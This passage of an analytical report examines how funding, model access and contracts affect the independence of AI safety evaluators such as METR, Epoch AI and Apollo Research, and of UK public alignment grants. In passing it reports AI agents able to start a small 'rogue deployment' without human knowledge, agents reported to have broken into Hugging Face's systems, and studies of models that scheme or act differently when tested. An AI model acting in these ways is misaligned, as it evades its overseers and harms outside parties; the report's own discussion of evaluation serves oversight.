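Free tokens also make some research look cheaper than it is. For example, a testing project might need $1 million in salaries and $1 million in tokens, while a theory project needs $1.5 million in salaries. The theory project is cheaper overall, but if the tokens are free, the testing project costs the evaluator $500,000 less. This can happen even if nobody at the company cares which project the evaluator chooses. A research director could correct for it by comparing projects as though the evaluator had to buy the tokens.

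Donations have also let METR do research that few AI companies would have commissioned. METR's *Why donate?* says that independent funding lets the organization pursue the most promising research directions. METR was asking for money when it wrote this, but it cites a good example, a randomized trial which found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

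### Gifts from the companies' employees

METR has become stricter about donations from people who work at AI companies. In an earlier appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees if the employees were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It cited these donations and its free access to models as examples of conflicting incentives.

That limit was loose, because an organization that got 49% of its income from AI company employees and had six months of costs in reserve would last only about a year if they all stopped giving after a harsh report. Excluding senior decision-makers also did little about other employees' financial interest in the results, since many people who work at AI companies own shares in them.

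METR now refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. "At the direction of" presumably covers employees who ask a charitable fund to send the money. The rule doesn't mention former employees, who may own just as many shares.

This refusal is becoming more expensive because Anthropic's 5,300 employees, whose donations METR won't accept, could soon be among the largest donors to AI safety. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its main workstreams in 2026. It also has to compete with AI companies for researchers, so a smaller budget limits whom it can hire.

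Refusing money doesn't remove personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client could not legally audit that client, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

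The comparison with accountants is fair, but their standard would be hard to apply in such a small field. Many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model have probably worked, studied or lived with people who build one. METR promises to disclose the conflicts it can't remove, which helps readers judge its reports.

### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also works for AI companies, governments and investment firms. Since 2025 it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and has audited a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. It also built a software engineering benchmark with METR. It asks six questions when choosing partners:

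- Will the partner make important decisions that affect AI?
- Will the project help Epoch AI understand something important about AI?
- Will the work be public?
- Will Epoch AI have full editorial independence over what it can publish?
- Can it learn from the partner?
- Is the price good?

The second question does the most to protect Epoch AI's research agenda, because it rules out work that would bring in money but teach Epoch AI nothing it wants to know. The first question partly weakens that protection. Epoch AI likes partners who make important decisions because they give it useful feedback about what to work on, so an AI company could influence its agenda openly, as a knowledgeable adviser. That might well improve the research, but AI companies know most about the questions that matter to them.

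Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it spends its profits mainly on public research. METR provides assessments for free, so its donors subsidize some of the world's most valuable companies, which could easily afford to pay.

Epoch AI's list of donors shows that its dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, not AI companies. Between June 2022 and October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave it about $47.8 million, about 96% of all the donations listed with an amount. Nearly half of that came in one general support grant of $22,732,096 in October 2026. The grant is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving's staff had recommended for three years, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments.

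The grant makes it easier for Epoch AI to turn down an AI company, but doing so would make it depend even more on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI lists its clients but not what they paid, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its income comes from AI companies or how much it would lose by refusing them.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, caused a public dispute in January 2025. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the organization approached several possible funders for the full version, then partnered with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

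OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling its o3 model in December. For several weeks, readers could not know that OpenAI owned this apparently independent test. Fortune (2025) reports that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%.

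A contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch AI had not told the benchmark's contributors about the funding. According to the post, most of them had believed that only Epoch AI would use their problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* puts the number of contributors at more than 60. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so OpenAI's terms do not explain all of the secrecy.

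None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Epoch AI can use the 50 problems with private solutions to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the rest. This check could reveal a large unfair advantage but would probably miss a small one, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would typically score from 13% to 37% on a random 50.

The evidence that OpenAI's money changed Epoch AI's agenda is also weak. Epoch AI already wanted to build the benchmark before it found a sponsor. But OpenAI's money determined how large the project became, and OpenAI then commissioned a harder set of problems. A philanthropic funder with the same budget might have let Epoch AI keep ownership and expand something else.

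Afterwards, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its public list now names OpenAI as the client for the original benchmark. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of a later set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in December 2025, but Epoch AI kept OpenAI as a client and lists it as the client for the software that checks the set's answers.

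### Dependence on access

METR's work with AI companies shows that an organization can depend on a company that pays it nothing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the companies had given METR non-public access and computing credits in informal pilots, without a formal commitment to continue. In resource dependence theory's terms, each company had complete discretion over a resource METR couldn't get elsewhere.

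METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the clearest evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it hard to stop.

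METR wrote a private report for each company, asked what non-public information it could use, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR called an improvement over some earlier agreements. Even so, METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the design of the exercise and its judgments along the way:

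- Any company could leave without METR telling the public, until it had approved the use of its information.
- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Letting companies leave silently could distort the report even if every sentence in it is accurate, because a reader who sees four companies named can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. If 20% of companies would get alarming results and half of those left, only about 11% of the remaining companies would have alarming results.

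METR said that it stood by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures, and that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. This is somewhat reassuring, and the main finding is unflattering to the companies. The unflattering claims that METR left out are harder to assess. A careful author would cut a weak and irrelevant claim anyway, so the omissions matter only if METR was less strict with weak claims that made a company look good. Outsiders can't check this, because METR alone decided which redactions were important enough to mention.

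A reader who commented on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. This was probably true in early 2026, when companies could refuse with few consequences. METR's leaders could reasonably have decided that a report companies could silently withdraw from was better than no report, but they had to make that choice even though no money was involved.

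Access can also make a change of direction harder to explain. METR uses six levels of confidentiality and tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see the model's outputs. If they learned from an unreleased model that a line of research was useless, they couldn't give donors the evidence for abandoning it.

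### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work mainly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model through training and internal use.

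In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. The companies that signed that month's White House accord also committed to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the whole industry was suddenly paying attention to a few small organizations that had received relatively little attention for their work testing models.

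The agreements that followed give evaluators very different rights:

| Evaluator and company | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
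| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks of checking alignment tests | Own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for METR and SecureBio. The nonprofit Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

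OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

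Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

The negotiations suggest that evaluators can gain bargaining power. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and within two weeks METR had the right to publish without approval. Anthropic said the article did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies needed credible evaluators because they had publicly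 promised independent evaluation, and there were few to choose from. Less established evaluators got worse terms, since Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports from firms it hadn't worked with before.

### Who pays the evaluators

Neither company has a settled way to pay for this work. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

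Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one evaluation contract, but it has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such arrangements. If a harsh report might endanger a much bigger sales partnership, readers can learn little about the conflict of interest from the fee for the report.

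Nonprofits have mostly offered to work for free. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments. If each person costs $250,000 a year, the six METR staff at Anthropic would cost METR's donors $1.5 million a year. A nonprofit that works for free avoids depending on the company's fees, but may need more money from its dominant funder.

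By contrast, Apollo Research asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, because its leaders want evaluation to become a normal, well-funded industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses any payment that depends on the results, as well as other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluations.

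These rules stop a company from paying for a particular answer, but the company can still hire someone else next time, as the plants in Gujarat could. Apollo is now a company with investors, so losing a major client could also make it harder for Apollo to raise money.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is harder to classify. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug a training run, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If an evaluator's owners might sell it to a company it assesses, limiting its fees would not remove the conflict of interest.

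### Audits and other research

Embedded work could grow into a lasting industry once governments require it. Illinois will require audits of AI companies from 2028, and California's auditor registry gives organizations another reason to present themselves as auditors. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asked experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should have to be.

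Legally requiring audits would make evaluators' income steadier, because a company couldn't respond to a bad report by giving up audits. It would protect an individual evaluator much less if the company could still pick a more lenient one, as companies could in Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory.

Steady demand for audits might tie alignment organizations to testing. An auditor needs secure computers, lawyers, confidentiality training and staff the AI company will approve. These are expensive and of little use for theoretical research. An organization that has paid for them and hired people to do audits will find it harder to decide later that audits aren't worth doing.

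The work takes up a noticeable share of the available researchers. METR names more than 25 technical staff, so if all six people at Anthropic are among them, one company takes up just over a fifth of that group. METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. Its technical staff include Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop Redwood's control agenda. His move shows that evaluators recruit from the same small group as everyone else, though he may well be doing equally original research at METR.

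Confidentiality could reduce the supply further. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR has projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule presumably applies to individuals, not organizations. An evaluation organization would still need a separate team for each company, leaving fewer people free for other work.

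But the case that audits displace other research is far from complete. Audits may pay for people no donor would have funded, and they can produce research that would be impossible from outside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI, including a test of training methods meant to prevent models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Apollo's researchers also studied how models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An alignment group might have chosen to study either subject even without a client.

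Apollo Research's interest in auditing predates the demand for it from AI companies. Apollo published three posts on embedded evaluations between September 29 and October 1, 2026, just after the companies' pledges, but it had set out its theory of how audits reduce risk in November 2023. METR likewise added risk assessment as a workstream almost a year before the pledges. A better test of whether this demand limits their freedom to change direction will come when one of them wants to leave this work.

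Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds evaluations around an AI company's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute in public. This makes it harder for the company to rely on vague assurances, but the evaluator may end up studying only the questions that the company's claims raise. Apollo reduces that risk by proposing four claims that every safety case about scheming should make, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. But a researcher who thought safety cases were a mistaken idea would still need time and money from outside the audit.

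### What the safeguards leave open

Publication rights let an evaluator report bad news, but companies usually keep control over some of the evidence. OpenAI can't redact Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavorable, though it can withhold confidential evidence that supports them. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

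Transluce's terms leave a larger gap because it will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results. Apollo and METR both worry about dangers that arise before release. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but donors and other researchers won't see them.

Disclosure lets readers discount a report that an evaluator wrote under poor conditions. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. SecureBio promises to disclose when limited access probably affected its judgment of a model's risks. Disclosure would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath, but it would not have changed who owned the benchmark's math problems.

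Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR's *Careers* notes that METR contributed to it. A common standard makes it easier to compare reports and harder for an evaluator to leave out an embarrassing restriction. An evaluator can also cite it in negotiations when a company offers less. But companies still decide whether to offer better conditions, and Transluce's pilot shows that an evaluator can document its conditions under AEF-1 and still accept a ban on publishing some results.

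Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a central pool, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. This arrangement would give more protection to an evaluator that angers one company than to one that angers all of them, for instance by arguing that nobody should build the next generation of models. The pool would be safer if the companies couldn't replace the people who run it.

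A limit on the share of income that comes from AI companies is the simplest safeguard an organization can adopt by itself, but it works only if it counts everything the companies provide. Suppose an evaluator spends $6 million a year, has $3 million in reserves, and gets $1.2 million a year from AI companies, the most its 20% limit allows. If it gives up audits and loses that income, its reserves last 30 months. If it must also buy $1.2 million worth of tokens a year that the companies used to provide free for its other research, the reserves last only 15 months. Before choosing a limit, the board should ask the companies to price the tokens and ask its researchers which projects would stop without them.

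## Case reports on government grants and contracts

An alignment organization that wants to depend less on AI companies and on a single foundation can apply for public money. A government has no AI model to sell, though it has other goals. It can pay through research grants, programs that release money as teams reach milestones, or contracts for services. Most of the evidence comes from calls for proposals, standard agreements and official announcements, which show what the rules allow officials to do but not how strictly officials apply those rules.

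### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about 7.5% of all applications.

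The average grant was about £450,000, enough to pay one researcher $250,000 a year for almost two and a half years. Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the size of the whole fund.

Applicants choose their own research question within a broad subject that the government sets. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It lists problems by academic discipline, but UK AISI also welcomes proposals on other problems. The first winners were varied. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system that tracks how trustworthy its sources are and has one component check another's hypotheses. A group of economists is studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford team is testing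 a more predictable way to train them.

An organization could therefore win money for a new research agenda that its dominant funder dislikes. However, applications must pass all five of the fund's criteria, one of which favours practical results. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. Some of the funded work is quite abstract, so the assessors seem to interpret this criterion generously.

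### What the agreement lets each side change

An organization has much less freedom once it has signed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) distinguishes the grants from unrestricted gifts, and UK AISI's *How to apply* describes the agreement for government-funded projects as standard and not open to negotiation. The version that DSIT publishes gives the two sides quite different rights:

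| | Recipient | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Change the research | Only if both sides sign a variation | Yes, with reasonable written notice |
| Change the amount | Only if both sides sign a variation | Yes, with reasonable written notice |
| Add another funder's money to the project | Only if the department agrees | Can refuse at its sole discretion |
| Use the results | Owns them | Can reuse, publish and sell them without paying |
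| End the agreement without a reason | 30 working days' notice | 30 working days' notice |

A team that loses confidence in its question in the second month can't spend the rest of the grant on a better one unless the department agrees. The team also needs written consent to change the use of equipment it bought with the grant, so it couldn't move processors to a new project without asking. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes training because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already, so the grant wouldn't pay to retrain interpretability researchers as theorists.

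The recipient's best protection is its right to leave after about six weeks. The recipient usually has little unspent money to return, because the government pays after the work is done. But UK AISI warns that funders may ask for a partial refund if a team can't complete its project and has no valid reason.

The department can also end the grant on six weeks' notice, so the grant adds little to an organization's runway. The organization can count on only those six weeks before it has to draw on its reserves, whereas a promised year of general support would give it twelve months.

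Many of the projects are also short. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A team on a short project can move on from a bad question sooner, but it has little time to find its next grant.

Recipients should normally be able to publish. DSIT counts publication as an allowable cost for research grants, and its confidentiality clause covers only information that belongs to the department. But UK AISI told applicants that funders would decide any limits on publication case by case, so a team should settle those limits before it signs. Other backers of the fund may use different agreements.

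### A public fund with company money

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about 21% of its total funding. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, but not what each contributed. Companies that develop or sell AI therefore supplied at least a fifth of the fund and possibly much more. The other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences.

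OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the gift does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it support more projects it has already vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because UK AISI published its topics in July 2025 and stopped taking applications that September, five months before OpenAI announced its gift. At the average grant size, the gift would pay for about 12 projects.

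OpenAI also argued for funding work unlike its own, on the grounds that today's main methods might fail on more capable systems and that outside researchers can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans. If the fund follows that reasoning, OpenAI's money could make the field's agendas more varied. The corporate funding that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed had the opposite effect, favouring research with commercial uses.

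The fund partly separates OpenAI from the researchers, much as the central pool in Gujarat separated plants from auditors. A grantee that publishes something embarrassing about OpenAI's models doesn't have to ask OpenAI to renew its grant. But UK AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, and officials who hope for another gift have a reason to avoid topics that would annoy a large backer.

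Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to its donors or grantees. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Bengio and Zico Kolter among its expert advisers. Bengio's nonprofit won a grant, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Kolter was already advising the fund before OpenAI's gift became public, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest throughout its assessment. It would be hard to find expert advisers without such ties in so small a field.

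An organization that limits its income from AI companies could count the company-funded part of an Alignment Project grant toward the limit. Based on the published figures, that part would be at least £93,000 of an average grant. This rule is cautious, because a company can't withdraw its money from a single grantee as easily as it could cancel a contract.

### Programs built around milestones

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program tries to develop numerical safety guarantees for AI, comparable to those that Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, says people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA chose this goal and then invited teams to work on parts of it:

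| Call | Money available | Expected awards |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (April 2024) | Up to £3.5M for the first year | 10–16 |
| Software (February 2025) | £14.2M | 3–6 teams |
| Machine learning, phase 2 (June 2025) | £18M | 1 team |

The figures for the first two calls come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* and a later notice on the same site. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) gives the budget for the third.

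In the machine learning call, applicants proposed milestones, and the winner would then settle the final version with program staff. ARIA also asked for what it called light-touch reports on progress and costs every quarter, whereas DSIT's standard agreement requires monthly reports. A team can influence how it pursues the program's goal, but ARIA has already chosen that goal. A team that came to believe numerical guarantees were impossible for advanced AI would have no obvious place in the program.

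ARIA's standard terms also tie money to particular work. Its *Standard Grant Funding Letter* offers a grant for named project activities, up to a maximum sum. Under a research contract, ARIA gets rights to use the intellectual property that the project produces.

The goal of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program stayed the same, but the expertise it needed changed quickly. Within 15 months, ARIA had issued calls for mathematicians, then software developers, then a machine learning team. An official notice for one call specified 12 months and no renewal, although Find a Tender lists an option for additional funding and scope. ARIA had planned these stages, but an organization that hires mathematicians for one stage may have to find other money for them in the next.

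The £18 million call also shows how a public funder can become dominant. ARIA wanted a single team to work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, at about £9 million a year. An organization founded to do this work would depend on ARIA from its first day. It might have hardly any freedom to leave ARIA's agenda, even with excellent researchers and modern computers.

### METR's contract with the European AI Office

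METR's public funding constrains it much less. It has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. METR helps the office with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR says the contract is a small part of its income and that donations are its main source.

METR doesn't state the contract's value in its public description, but an evaluator can afford to lose a small contract. If the contract provides 5% of the evaluator's income, a reserve of six months' costs could cover the loss for ten years, so the evaluator can refuse an extension if officials want work it considers useless.

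The contract's subject also fits research METR had already begun on whether AI agents might act against human intentions and whether people could detect it. The contract is thus only weak evidence that public money changed METR's direction, and it probably distracts staff less than unrelated consulting would. They may learn what a regulator needs to know, and the regulator gets help from people who have tested the most advanced models.

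A contract usually gives the payer stronger claims on the work than a grant. Under the Commission's usual terms for service contracts, the EU owns the results, while the recipient of a DSIT grant owns the results of its work. METR's description of the contract doesn't cover who may publish the work or how either side can end the agreement. Another evaluator would need to know both before signing a similar contract, particularly if it wanted to use the same methods in its public research.

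Advising a regulator can also create a conflict of interest. An evaluator that helps design official tests could later charge companies to run them, which would give it a reason to recommend tests it already knows how to do. This concern applies less to METR, which accepts no payment for risk assessments.

### When governments change their priorities

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that UKAuthority describes as placing the emphasis on security. The institute also said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so researchers on those subjects had reason to expect less support from it.

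Alignment researchers did better, because five months later the same institute launched the Alignment Project. Its two challenges describe dangerous AI behaviour as a risk to "our collective security", and much alignment research fits that description with no change in methods. The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened soon after the name change, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse.

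The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new mission put more weight on national security and the competitiveness of American companies. An organization that had argued for public money on the grounds of "safety" would have had to rewrite its case in both countries within five months.

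American research grants became less secure in the same year. The National Science Foundation, a major public funder of computer science, ended many grants early because they no longer matched its priorities. Its announced targets included research on misinformation and diversity, but not alignment. That summer it also suspended grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, during a dispute between the university and the Trump administration, including grants for mathematics unrelated to the dispute. A federal judge later ordered it to restore the grants. A public funder can therefore stop paying for reasons that neither the researchers nor the officials who chose the project can control.

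The Alignment Project's plans changed within months. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), DSIT promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI had said on its website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, but a team that spent the spring revising had nowhere to submit its proposal that summer. A six-month project that began in March would have ended around the start of September with no second round to apply to. Universities can move staff to teaching or other grants, but a small nonprofit might have to lay them off, and it might not qualify for the academic grants.

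Few recipients have publicly described how such changes affected them, so it is hard to know how much research stopped. Officials also have reason to present a change in priorities as a success. An organization can protect itself by not counting on money from a promised funding round until the round opens.

### Paperwork, late money and limits on advocacy

Applying for public money can take a lot of time. Suppose each initial application to the Alignment Project took one person a week, and each full application took another four weeks. The 800 applicants and 101 shortlisted teams would have spent about 1,200 weeks to win 60 grants, or 20 weeks per grant. At $250,000 a year, that time is worth about $96,000, or 16% of the average grant. Shortlisted teams did benefit from applying, because institute staff helped them improve their plans and budgets.

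DSIT normally pays winners monthly, after they have done and paid for the work. For example, a team whose six-month project costs £100,000 a month and starts on April 1 must submit its April claim by mid-May. If officials approve the claim at once and take the full 30 days to pay, the money arrives in mid-June, when the team has already spent about £250,000. An organization with £500,000 in reserves would have half of them tied up. In exceptional cases, UK AISI may make one advance payment.

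The grant also does little to help an organization build reserves. It covers all eligible costs, and the simplest option adds 20% of labour costs for overheads such as rent and administration. On a project with £300,000 of labour costs, that is £60,000. An organization whose overheads are actually 30% of labour costs would have to find another £30,000 or justify a higher claim. UK AISI also excludes contingency costs, so an organization can't set aside part of the grant for a change of direction.

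Recipients can't spend the money on lobbying, but they can use it to give evidence to parliamentary committees, answer relevant public consultations, and offer ministers independent advice that fits the grant's purpose. These rules suit a technical group that sometimes advises on policy. An organization like MIRI, which wants governments to suspend frontier AI research, would have to pay for its campaign with other money and keep careful records showing that it had.

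Two clauses could make even separately funded campaigners cautious. DSIT can treat it as a default if a recipient's director or employee brings the department into disrepute, or if the recipient takes money from another funder whose activities seem likely to damage the department's reputation. It can then demand back the whole grant, though it must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problem the department considers fixable. Even if officials rarely use these powers, an organization with small reserves might soften its criticism of the government because it couldn't afford to repay.

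The government has a stake in the findings. In DSIT's announcement, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research addresses it. Research that made AI safer would serve both the minister's goal and the researchers'. But a government that wants people to use AI would be less pleased to learn that nobody could yet make a popular system safe, even though that finding would be just as valuable to the public.

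Public money has advantages that private donors can't easily match. UK AISI publishes its selection criteria, uses an assessment panel that excludes the staff who helped applicants, and lets public auditors check how recipients spend the money. Regulators and skeptical readers may therefore trust the research more than if an AI company had paid for it directly. Governments could also become much larger funders, since even £27 million is a tiny part of a national budget.

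An organization considering a new agenda may benefit most from a public grant by using it to fund a trial. It could propose a six-month project on the new question while general support continues to pay for most of its staff. If the project fails, the organization can return to its old work without having dismissed anyone. If it succeeds, the organization will have results to show its dominant funder before asking for money to move everyone else to the new agenda.
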